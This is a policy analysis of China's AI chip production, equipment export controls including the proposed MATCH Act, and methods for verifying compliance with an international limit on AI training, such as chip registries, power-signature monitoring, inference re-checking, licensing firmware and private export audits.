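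Epoch AI's figures could also be too high. If no Chinese company could make HBM in volume in November, 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM seems high for 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips this year, an average of $8,000 each for 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR may be much cheaper, or Huawei may keep many chips for its own data centres, but the chip count may also be too high.

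Past forecasts of China's chip production have tended to be too low. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year and might make fewer. Later estimates put the number at about 800,000, largely because Huawei had stockpiled so many foreign dies and so much foreign memory. Blablová and Rahman also concluded that China would remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, and Epoch AI now concludes the same.

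China is furthest behind in how many chips it can make, but the more bullish claims mostly compare single chips. An analyst quoted by Global Times says the gap with the frontier is "no longer wide", and Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Also comparing single chips, Blablová and Rahman found a threefold gap between the best American and Chinese ones, while Epoch AI now finds a nearly sevenfold gap. Part of that increase arises because the older comparison used 16-bit numbers and the newer one used 4-bit numbers, which suit Nvidia's recent chips especially well.

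Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* reported in September that Huawei's Ascend 960DT chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei would then have a better chip sooner, but it would still need enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to build it in large numbers.

### Whether equipment controls keep the supply concentrated

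China is so far behind partly because other countries won't sell it the best tools. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and it extended the ban to the most advanced DUV machines in 2023. The United States restricts sales to China by its own toolmakers, as well as sales of HBM. Supporters say these controls keep AI chip production in a few companies under friendly governments. Critics say the controls are pushing China to build a separate industry that nobody else will be able to influence.

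The supporters' best evidence comes from lithography. The dies SMIC makes for Huawei hold about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's best, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Huawei made the dies in the 950 smaller than those in the 910C, probably because a large die from SMIC is too likely to contain a defect. Better access to chipmaking tools would directly relax these limits.

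The critics can point to the market for other tools. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says that more restrictions would speed this up. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges that Chinese tools for etching and for depositing thin films are already good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, though they may be slower and in short supply. If Western toolmakers lost their Chinese customers, they would also have less money for the research that keeps them ahead.

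China would probably be trying to make its own chips even without the US export controls. The Chinese government identified hardware as a weak point in its 2017 AI plan. The city of Hefei paid for about 80% of the first phase of CXMT's original project, which began in 2016, and the company had run up losses of about 37 billion yuan by 2025. Beijing has also turned away most of the H200s that China could have bought.

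The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese factories by giving them a reason to buy local tools. A chipmaker that could buy the best foreign tool had little reason to use a worse local one, and toolmakers improve by having customers. The effect of a ban therefore likely depends on how far behind China is in making each tool. If China is close to the frontier, a ban mostly gives local suppliers more customers, but if it is a decade or more behind, as it seems to be in EUV, a ban denies it a tool it cannot get any other way.

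Export controls also work badly when buyers expect them, because buyers can stockpile before the controls take effect. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Chinese buyers also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before controls on it took effect in December 2024.

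Huawei is also looking for a way round the limits on lithography. Its plan, called LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of logic on another so that more transistors fit into the same area. According to Epoch AI, export controls do not cover most of the tools that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

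Stacking large dies is very hard, however. If 70% of phone dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. A stack needs two good ones:

Phone dies: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%

Large AI dies: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5%

These figures assume that Huawei stacks dies without testing them first, and leave out bonding failures. Huawei is starting with phones and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. By then Nvidia should have been stacking denser dies for two years. But anyone who wants to keep the supply concentrated might do better to look at the bonding tools now, while China still imports them.

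### The MATCH Act and the allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make allies tighten their rules to match America's. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026. The vote was 36 to 8, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Like the Chip Security Act, it is due to go into the annual defence bill and will become law only if that bill passes.

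The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is the text that the committee considered. It works like this:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies list the "key chokepoint" equipment. These are tools that no country of concern, such as China, makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The text also puts some tools on the list automatically.
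2. Diplomats ask the allies that make such equipment to adopt equivalent controls.
3. After 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, the agencies tell Congress which allies have not done so.
4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to equipment from those allies, and requires a licence for servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories.

The Senate's version of the bill gives allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The office of Senator Andy Kim, a sponsor of the bill, says it covers every facility run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Its legal basis is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims the right to control foreign goods that depend on American technology.

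Servicing may matter more than new sales. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, whereas American toolmakers are barred from servicing the most advanced plants. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without such help. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories, and unauthorised suppliers already sell many of the parts. Hindustan Times adds that a Chinese lithography company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Eastland reports that Congress has softened the servicing provisions. Earlier versions would have banned servicing of restricted tools outright, while the latest lets companies ask for American permission. The effect will therefore depend on how often the Commerce Department grants it.

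ChinaTalk also expects the Act to make the controls almost permanent, because no president could undo them alone. But the House committee's version would expire after five years. If the final version keeps that limit, the Act would lapse around the end of 2031, roughly when Huawei hopes stacking will give its chips the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said so publicly on a visit to Beijing in November, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, reportedly plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The Dutch object mainly to the method. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own export policy and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks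 Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany and the European Commission oppose the bill too. Money is also at stake, because ASML expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China.

Japan restricts sales of some chipmaking equipment to China but, like the Netherlands, lets its companies service machines that they could no longer sell to the same factory. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, so Japan also has an economic reason to keep its restrictions limited.

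The United States has persuaded the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment before. According to Amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment during Trump's first term, and an EUV machine bound for China was never shipped. In 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of two DUV models that Washington had begun to control. The bill's supporters answer that talks about servicing have gone on since the Biden administration without closing the gap. Trying to compel allies has worked less well. In 1982 Ronald Reagan ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told them to carry on, and he withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison imperfect because the Dutch and Japanese have already accepted some similar American claims of authority over chips.

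A restraint regime would need the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, because their companies make tools that every advanced chip factory depends on. Those governments would have to help count the tools and perhaps withhold them from a state that broke the rules. A dispute over the MATCH Act would not necessarily prevent this cooperation, but it could make it harder to secure.

### Few factories, or governable ones

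The supply of AI chips is concentrated if only a few factories make them, which leaves inspectors few places to watch, and controlled if a government that has accepted the rules can give those factories orders. People often treat the two as the same thing.

China's chip industry is very concentrated. It has one foundry making 7-nanometre-class chips, Huawei's two new plants, and one leading memory maker, whose three working factories are in Hefei and Beijing. If China joined an agreement to limit AI development, inspectors would have perhaps a dozen more sites to watch, which is much less work than searching for smuggled chips. The Chinese government could also order the companies to cooperate, since it part-owns or subsidises the important ones.

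Output would be harder to count at SMIC than at TSMC, though, because poor yields make it easier to pass off working dies as scrap. Suppose SMIC processes 38,000 wafers for the Ascend 950 and declares a yield of 40% when the true figure is 45%. It could set aside enough dies for about 134,000 extra chips, or 68,000 H100e. Those chips could exceed the draft agreement's limit in half a day. Inspectors would have to watch the failed dies being destroyed, as well as recording each die when it is tested. Memory would need the same checks, because CXMT loses three-quarters of what it makes.

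None of this would be possible if China stayed out. Outsiders would have to infer production from the number of machines, satellite images and occasional teardowns. This is easier while most of the lithography machines are foreign. ASML knows how many it has sold and has engineers working beside many of them, so Western governments can estimate an upper limit on what Chinese factories could produce. Each Chinese-made machine makes that estimate less reliable. A ban on servicing would also send some of the people best placed to know what the machines are doing home or into Chinese companies.

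A separate supply chain matters even if China joins an agreement, because China could later leave. If it depended on imports, it would then get no more chips or spare parts and its stock would slowly wear out, but with its own factories it could keep making chips. Domestic production would make little difference in the first months, since China had about 2 million H100e by the end of 2025 and makes perhaps 70,000 more a month. Over five or ten years it would make a large difference, and the threat to cut China off would by then deter very little.

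Equipment controls can both help and harm a future regime. They limit how many unmonitored chips China can make, which is useful while no agreement exists. But they don't reveal where any chips are, and they encourage China to replace the foreign tools that give others information and leverage. On the evidence so far, the benefit is larger than the harm, because China still can't make the lithography machines it needs and, on Epoch AI's estimates, won't be able to before 2030. After that, the harm could quickly outweigh the benefit. If governments wanted to trade equipment and servicing for inspections, they would have the most to offer in the next few years.

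### Allied factories and chips without giant ones

New plants in allied countries are much less of a worry. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories by 2030, according to Epoch AI, and TSMC is building outside Taiwan. This gives inspectors more sites to visit, but the companies keep records and answer to governments that already enforce export controls. The new plants also make it less likely that an earthquake or a war over Taiwan would destroy the one supply chain whose chips inspectors know how to count. The risk is that an ally might one day stay out of an agreement and be able to make chips entirely by itself. No country is close to being self-sufficient today, since each relies on others for machines, memory or both.

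A chip plant's location does not reliably show who controls it. Samsung and SK Hynix run some of their largest memory plants in China but keep those plants' records in Seoul. The House text of the MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China from most of its restrictions.

More speculatively, useful AI chips may stop needing the most advanced factories. Huawei's use of slower memory in the 950PR is a small step in that direction, as is stacking older logic. Chinese researchers are working on chips that compute inside memory. China already makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. If a new design allowed 28-nanometre factories to make chips good enough for AI training, the number of factories to watch would rise from a few to a great many.

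That would probably be the worst development for counting chips, because it would end both concentration and control, but nothing suggests it is near. A chip with much larger transistors does less computing for the same area and power, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Very inefficient chips would also need a lot more electricity, which would make the data centre easier to find.

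## Checking what chips are used for

Even if inspectors and location checks confirmed that every AI chip in the United States and China was in a declared data centre, the two governments would not know what the chips were doing. To enforce a training limit, monitors have to establish that none of the chips is helping to train a forbidden model, without learning companies' trade secrets or states' military secrets.

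### What monitors have to establish

In Baker and colleagues' approach, the owner of a data centre declares what its chips did, including the models they trained or ran and the code and data they used. Monitors then need to check whether the declared work happened as described, whether the rules allow it, and whether the chips did anything else.

The hardest part is ruling out other uses when the limit is as low as the draft agreement's, because a violation can be a tiny share of a data centre's work. On a site with 100,000 H100s, someone could break the limit in a month using 1% of the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that small jobs could go undetected because they fall within the margins of error of physical sensors.

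A full declaration also contains nearly everything a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues suggest sending it to a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and can guard. The cluster would process the model, code and data and release only a short verdict on compliance. They list building such clusters as one of the unsolved problems.

### Counters and signed logs on the chip

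An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Compute metering would turn these counts into evidence by having the chip sign a running total that its owner could not alter.

If the chips in a cluster report fewer than 10²⁴ operations in total, nobody can have used that cluster alone for a forbidden training run. But a thousand H100s serving customers at 40% of their peak speed would pass that number in a month without training anything, so for a busy cluster, monitors also need to know what the operations were for.

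Under one proposal, a chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on and keep a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The developer would later hand over the records of its training run. Monitors would check that the snapshots match the records, and repeat a few short stretches of training to see whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. These "proof-of-training" protocols still depend on rules of thumb, and nobody has proved them secure.

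Monitors who rely on a chip's own reports have to trust the company that designed it, the foundry that made it and the firmware it runs. The H100 can sign reports about itself, but Nvidia built this feature for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, the chip's confidential mode did not work across several chips at once, while frontier training uses thousands.

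Some researchers propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, but nobody had made one by April. Its design could be open source, so that American and Chinese engineers could both examine it.

A state has years of physical access to its own chips, so any of these protections can fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the realistic aim is to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find, an approach similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's for nuclear material.

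### Power meters

Monitors can take much less on trust if they install their own power meter, because training produces a distinctive pattern of power use. Chips that are training a model together all compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that are answering customers' questions have no such shared cycle.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power use and wrote a program to follow this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with false alarms 1% of the time.

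They then tried eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the program still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93–267%, so a job that would take a thousand chips one month would take them about 1.9 to 3.7 months.

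These data are simulated, however, and the run that the program is meant to detect uses 90% of the simulated data centre's power for AI work. Four smaller training runs, which count as normal activity, use 1.25% each. A thousand chips on a site with 100,000 would use less than that. The results therefore suggest that an operator could not secretly turn a whole data centre over to training, but not that a meter at the gate would detect a run just large enough to break the draft's limit. Meters on individual racks would be more likely to detect one. With either kind of meter, the program detects a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

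Measurements closer to the chip can be very accurate. Kimpson and colleagues report that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work 97% of the time with a probe on a chip's power cables. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98.2% using the chip's own readings, but only 43–87% on the hardest workloads when disguised. Even with 97% accuracy, if a data centre ran 10,000 honest jobs a day and the method misjudged 3% of them, monitors would have 300 false leads to follow daily.

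Better data are starting to appear. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements from an Nvidia H200, including some of training hidden inside workloads declared as inference. However, the measurements come from a single chip, which is much simpler than a data centre.

### Traffic between chips

Training usually requires chips to exchange a lot of data, which monitors could record or limit.

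*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making a time-stamped hash of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. Monitors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. They would have to trust the recording equipment, but the operator would not have to hand over all its data in advance. A match would show that the declaration was complete, but not that the work was allowed.

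Limiting how fast chips can exchange data is a blunter method. BIS once asked for comments on chips that could exchange less than one gigabyte a second with anything outside an approved group. A small group of chips could still run a finished model, but ordinary large-scale training would become very slow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips, which could help identify connected chips and cap their number. Encryption would also help protect models from theft, so companies might want it anyway.

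No chip has such a limit yet, and newer training methods are making one less useful. Low-communication training is designed for ordinary internet connections, most of which are slower than a limit of one gigabyte (eight gigabits) a second. A limit strict enough to stop these methods could interfere with a lot of legitimate work.

### Re-running a sample of inference

If an operator says its chips were answering customers, monitors can check by running the same model on some of the same questions and comparing the answers. But the answers often differ even when the operator is honest. In one test, the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input, even with the setting meant to remove randomness. The outputs varied because of tiny rounding differences, which depend on things like how busy the server is.

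In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell these differences from cheating. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. Monitors who know the seed that produced the random numbers can add the same ones, and in the experiments their choice matched the operator's over 98% of the time. When the choices differ, the method measures how much lower the operator's token scored than the monitors' choice, and averages this gap over many tokens. Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones.

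The researchers tested whether this would expose an operator who had quietly changed the model or its settings. They could almost perfectly detect a cheaper version of the model, with less precise parameters, from 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text). Detection scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Another version of the method, which compares compressed records of the model's internal activity, needed only two tokens to detect the cheaper model. The token method did worse when honest operators used a mixture of hardware. With one 30-billion-parameter model, its basic score then missed the smallest changes.

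The check takes little compute because monitors can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. A mathematical proof would require less trust, but one published system needs about 44 minutes to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

Monitors need the model's parameters, which most leading companies keep secret, so the jointly guarded cluster would be important here too. The method only tests whether inference was reported truthfully, and can expose hidden training only indirectly, by accounting for the chips' time. If verified answers accounted for 95% of the work that 100,000 H100s could have done, the remaining 5% would be enough to reach the draft's limit in about six days.

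Genuine inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the better ones. Generating the answers would pass the check, so monitors would need another way to detect the learning step.

### What a random sample can prove

Monitors can't repeat everything, but they don't have to. Suppose that 1% of an operator's declared answers are false and that monitors check 500 at random. Each answer has a 99% chance of being honest, so the chance that all 500 are honest is:

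0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

The monitors therefore have about a 99% chance of catching at least one false answer, whether the operator declared a million answers or a billion.

The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which answers the monitors will pick, and that the check always recognises a false one. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of catching one would fall to 92%. The chance also falls if the operator falsifies fewer answers. If only 0.1% were false, 500 checks would have a 39% chance of catching one, and monitors would need about 4,600 checks to get back to 99%.

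The check must also never reject an honest answer. If it wrongly rejected one in a thousand, an innocent operator would have a 39% chance of failing at least one of 500 checks. Monitors would then have to repeat any failed check, or treat a single failure as a reason to look more closely.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the declaration is complete. Even checking every declared answer would not reveal a training run that the operator left out.

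### Chips that need a licence to run

Licensing controls whether a chip can run, rather than monitoring what it does. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing design that a manufacturer could introduce through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that lets one particular chip run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, records that it has used the licence and counts down the cycles. When they run out, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

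Petrie's example is a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's use of an H100. The licence would show only that a regulator had allowed the chip to run, not what the chip was doing. But it would make hiding chips much less useful. An owner who keeps a cluster offline can ignore a location check indefinitely, but without new licences the chips would stop within about a week, even if nobody knew where they were.

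Short licences could run out, because Petrie would record each used licence in permanent memory on the chip, which may have room for only tens or hundreds of them. A hundred one-week licences would last less than two years. Longer licences would solve that problem, but with one-month licences a thousand chips could reach the draft's limit before they needed new licences.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which a chip whose licence had expired would slow to 1% of its normal performance. That would ruin most businesses, but 100,000 slowed chips could still do roughly the work of 1,000 at full speed.

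The hardest question is who should sign the licences. Petrie suggests that a licence could require signatures from several regulators. If every licence needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. But if either signature were enough, each government could license its own violations. A majority vote among several states might avoid both problems, though the United States and China would each worry about being outvoted.

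Nobody has deployed Petrie's licence design. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the main security features the licence needs, and in 2024 Petrie thought chips could have it within a year in the best case. He acknowledged that it would be vulnerable to physical attack, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the transistors on an H100-sized chip, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 a tight budget once designers add defences.

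Representative Foster's planned bill would require a licence for advanced chips. Congress would have to decide who issues the licences and what to do about the millions of chips already sold. A firmware update could extend the requirement to some of those chips, but only if their owners installed it.

### Inspectors, seals and cameras

Inspectors can count chips, compare the cabling with the declared layout, put tamper-evident seals on racks, and leave cameras running between visits. These checks can show that the hardware is where it should be and that nobody has changed it, but not what it is computing, because a rack of chips looks the same whichever model it is running.

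The host government has to let the inspectors in, and the inspectors have to trust their own seals and cameras. Both requirements are familiar from arms control, which may be why these methods are so popular. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven included on-site inspectors, while only three included firmware licences.

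Inspections also make the technical methods more believable. A signed log is better evidence if someone has confirmed that the chip that signed it is in the rack, as are power readings if a camera monitors the meter.

### The methods a treaty needs most

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are also the least mature. A year earlier, Barnett and colleagues had graded the readiness of several of the same methods:

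| Method | 2025 grade | 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High | Deployable now |
| Recognising training from outside measurements | High | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Metering on the chip | Low | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Not graded | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip | Low | Needs research and development |
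| Traffic limits in the chip | Low | Speculative |

The 2026 paper puts six mechanisms at the core of a treaty. Inspections and supply-chain controls are available now or close to it, but metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches still need research. Domestic regulators are better placed because they can order cloud companies to hand over their billing records.

The grades are individual researchers' judgements, and the later paper drew on the earlier one, so the agreement between the two papers is weak evidence. The high grade for recognising training from outside seems generous for checking on a rival, since a state with something to hide will not cooperate. The field is moving quickly. According to the 2026 paper, dated April, nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues published some in October, though only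 for simulated data.

### Why suspicion can be enough

An agreement can collapse even if nobody cheats. Barnett points out that states may stop relying on monitoring results if they think the chance that a rival has fooled the monitors is too high.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that China is cheating. If monitoring that would catch 90% of violations finds none in a year, Washington should lower its estimate to about 2%. But if it also thinks there is a 50% chance that China can fool the instruments completely, it should expect them to catch only 45% of violations. A year with no violations found should then lower its estimate only to 12%.

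China could be innocent in both cases, but in the second it would struggle to prove it, because more clean results from the same distrusted instruments would do little to reassure the United States. China might then expect the United States to resume training in secret, and prepare to do the same. O'Gara and colleagues call this a security dilemma, in which everyone races because they suspect everyone else already is. Discovering a serious flaw in a widely used chip could set off such a race, even if no one had exploited the flaw.

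Methods that fail for different reasons would make this less likely. A flaw in Nvidia's chips would not affect a power meter, and an engineer could report a secret project even if both failed. If three methods each missed 30% of violations independently, less than 3% of violations would escape all three. This is why Baker and colleagues want their six layers to be largely independent, though they expect that a determined state could, for now, evade the three technical ones.

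### Disclosing everything or switching off

Barnett suggests that if states don't trust the monitoring, they could let each other see everything their chips are running. Inspectors would see the code, data and models, so they would have to infer much less from power readings or samples. But AI companies would lose their most valuable secrets, and few armed forces would agree to it. A less intrusive version might restrict some data centres to models that anyone can already download. Monitors could then reproduce any answer without access to a secret model, although customers' questions would still need protecting. Either way, inspectors would have to confirm that they had seen everything.

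The last resort is to switch the chips off under a rival's inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. Checking that chips are off is also much easier than checking what they are used for. A thousand running H100s draw one or two megawatts, which is only about 1% of the load in a data centre with 100,000 busy chips but is very easy to detect when all the chips are supposed to be off.

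Governments would lose the useful work of every chip they switched off, but they could keep running the chips whose use monitors could verify. If monitors could verify the use of 80% of a world stock of 20 million H100e, governments would have to switch off only 4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better monitoring would therefore make governments more willing to sign an agreement.

If the United States holds 72% of the world's computing power and China holds 10%, the United States would lose about seven times as much as China in a complete switch-off. It would therefore have more to gain than China from monitoring that works well enough to leave the chips on.

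Chips that are off but still in their racks would also be easy to turn on again. If China expelled the inspectors and could use 2 million H100e for one training run, it could pass the draft's limit in about 20 minutes and match Grok 4's training compute in a week. The United States, with about 14 million, could match it in a day. Removing the networking equipment and storing it elsewhere under seal would slow either country down, perhaps by weeks, and give the other time to respond.

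## What governments could pay for now, and how soon it would work

Governments can start on much of what a restraint regime would need before deciding whether they want one. Several of the investments would also help the United States enforce the export controls it already has. They compare roughly like this:

| Investment | Rough cost | Time before it works | Who must act | Failure it reduces | Useful without restraint? |
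|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Probably low | About a year | Commerce Department, chip sellers | Losing track of chips | Yes |
| Private export audits | $2.50 per chip a year | Months | BIS, foreign buyers | Smuggling | Yes |
| More BIS staff | $179 million more a year | Probably a year or more | Congress, BIS | Smuggling | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | 10–30% of fines collected | Soon after a law passes | Congress | Smuggling, hidden sites | Yes |
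| Location checks | Up to $12.5 million a year | 6–12 months | Commerce Department, chip designers | Smuggling | Yes |
| Monitoring built into chips | Unclear | 5½–8 years | Chip designers, research funders | Distrust of monitoring | Partly |
| Joint US–China trials | Unclear | Depends on diplomacy | Both governments | Distrust of monitoring | Partly |

### A registry of chips

A chip registry is a central record of where each AI chip is and who holds it. Each chip would have an entry listing its serial number, model, owner and site, which the owner would have to update after selling, moving or scrapping the chip. Much of this information already exists in separate company and customs records, and a registry would let officials compare them. If Nvidia and its hardware partners had both reported their sales to Megaspeed, anyone comparing the reports would have seen that 50,000 chips were missing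 from Nvidia's figure.

Congress may be about to permit a chip registry without requiring one. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but not require it to. Rehman, who has no legal background, wants the registry to be compulsory because it would help with smuggling now and with verifying a treaty later. The registry provision may well have survived, since Eastland reports that the bill changed very little in the final negotiations. A registry also shouldn't cost companies much, as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects that companies without export licences would have readily available the information the bill lets Commerce request.

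An export registry would not cover the chips in American data centres, which hold about 72% of the world's AI computing power. China would presumably ask about those chips first. Barnett recommends requiring AI developers to report their hardware stockpiles to the government, which could fill part of that gap.

A registry also depends on honest reports. A smuggler could enter a false sale, so someone has to check a sample of the entries against the actual chips. But it's worth starting the registry before these checks are perfect, because companies close, merge and resell old servers, which makes the chips harder to trace each year.

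### Checks that could start within a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from IAPS, describes checks that could be in place in about a year. Some verify where a chip is, others who has it or what it is for.

To check where chips are, Avellar considers inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and would save them for high-risk exports. An auditor could instead direct staff at the site through a live video tour, which would cost less, but the staff could stage the tour or fake the video with AI. Timing signals to the chips would be cheap and nearly continuous, though it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. A regulator could time signals to every chip, then ask for a video tour or send an inspector when the results look wrong.

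Exporters would check a buyer's identity by using specialised software to search company filings for hidden ties to blacklisted firms. This could stop a sale to a buyer with such ties, but it wouldn't detect anything that happened after a sale.

To check the intended use, they would compare the buyer's stated plans for the chips with public records of its business. This check should catch mismatches like the Supermicro buyer's alleged lack of room for its servers. But it can't show what the chips compute, so it would do little to enforce a training limit.

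BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could do any of this work. Avellar favours methods that rely on private companies, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a system of private audits in which buyers of certain chips would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, perhaps an accounting firm or a company that already inspects traded goods. The auditor would make random visits, count the servers and examine a few of them closely. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

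If 28% of the 6 million AI chips that Nvidia expected to sell in 2025 went abroad, auditing them would take about 1,400 inspections a year and cost about $4 million.

Inspections with a 95% chance of detecting diverted chips within six months are too slow to enforce limits on AI development. If the chance of detection is steady, it is about 39% in any one month, so someone with a thousand diverted H100s would probably finish a forbidden training run before an auditor noticed the chips were gone. Raising the monthly chance to 95% would take six times as many inspections, at about $15 per chip a year, which is still a tiny part of a chip's price.

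Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. BIS has some experience from its validated end-user programme, which gives approved foreign buyers easier access to controlled goods. But Holland & Knight notes that the rule BIS issued in November abolished the data-centre version of the validated end-user programme.

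The main weakness is that the buyer pays the auditor, who will want to keep the customer. BIS could penalise auditors who didn't carry out their approved plans, but it would first have to detect those failures. BIS might do better to assign auditors at random, with buyers paying into a common fund.

### More people at BIS

BIS enforces export controls on a huge range of goods with a small staff. Its head, Kessler, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials stationed abroad, and more leads than it could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Fewer than 200 of the staff are special agents, according to a report in The Atlantic cited in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald.

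Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS made 1,840 checks on the users of exported goods in 73 countries in its 2025 fiscal year. Grunewald's method would need almost as many checks for AI chips alone.

The administration has asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million in fiscal year 2027. The unit would have 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the new staff would include 290 agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. A House spending bill would give BIS as a whole the $450 million it requested, which is $215 million more than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Avellar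 thinks even this would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is possible but far from certain. Penalties totaled $324 million in 2025, more than the whole proposed enforcement budget, but only $16 million in 2024. One case, against the software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025. If enforcement works, companies will also commit fewer violations and so pay less in fines, which makes fines a poor test of whether the money was well spent.

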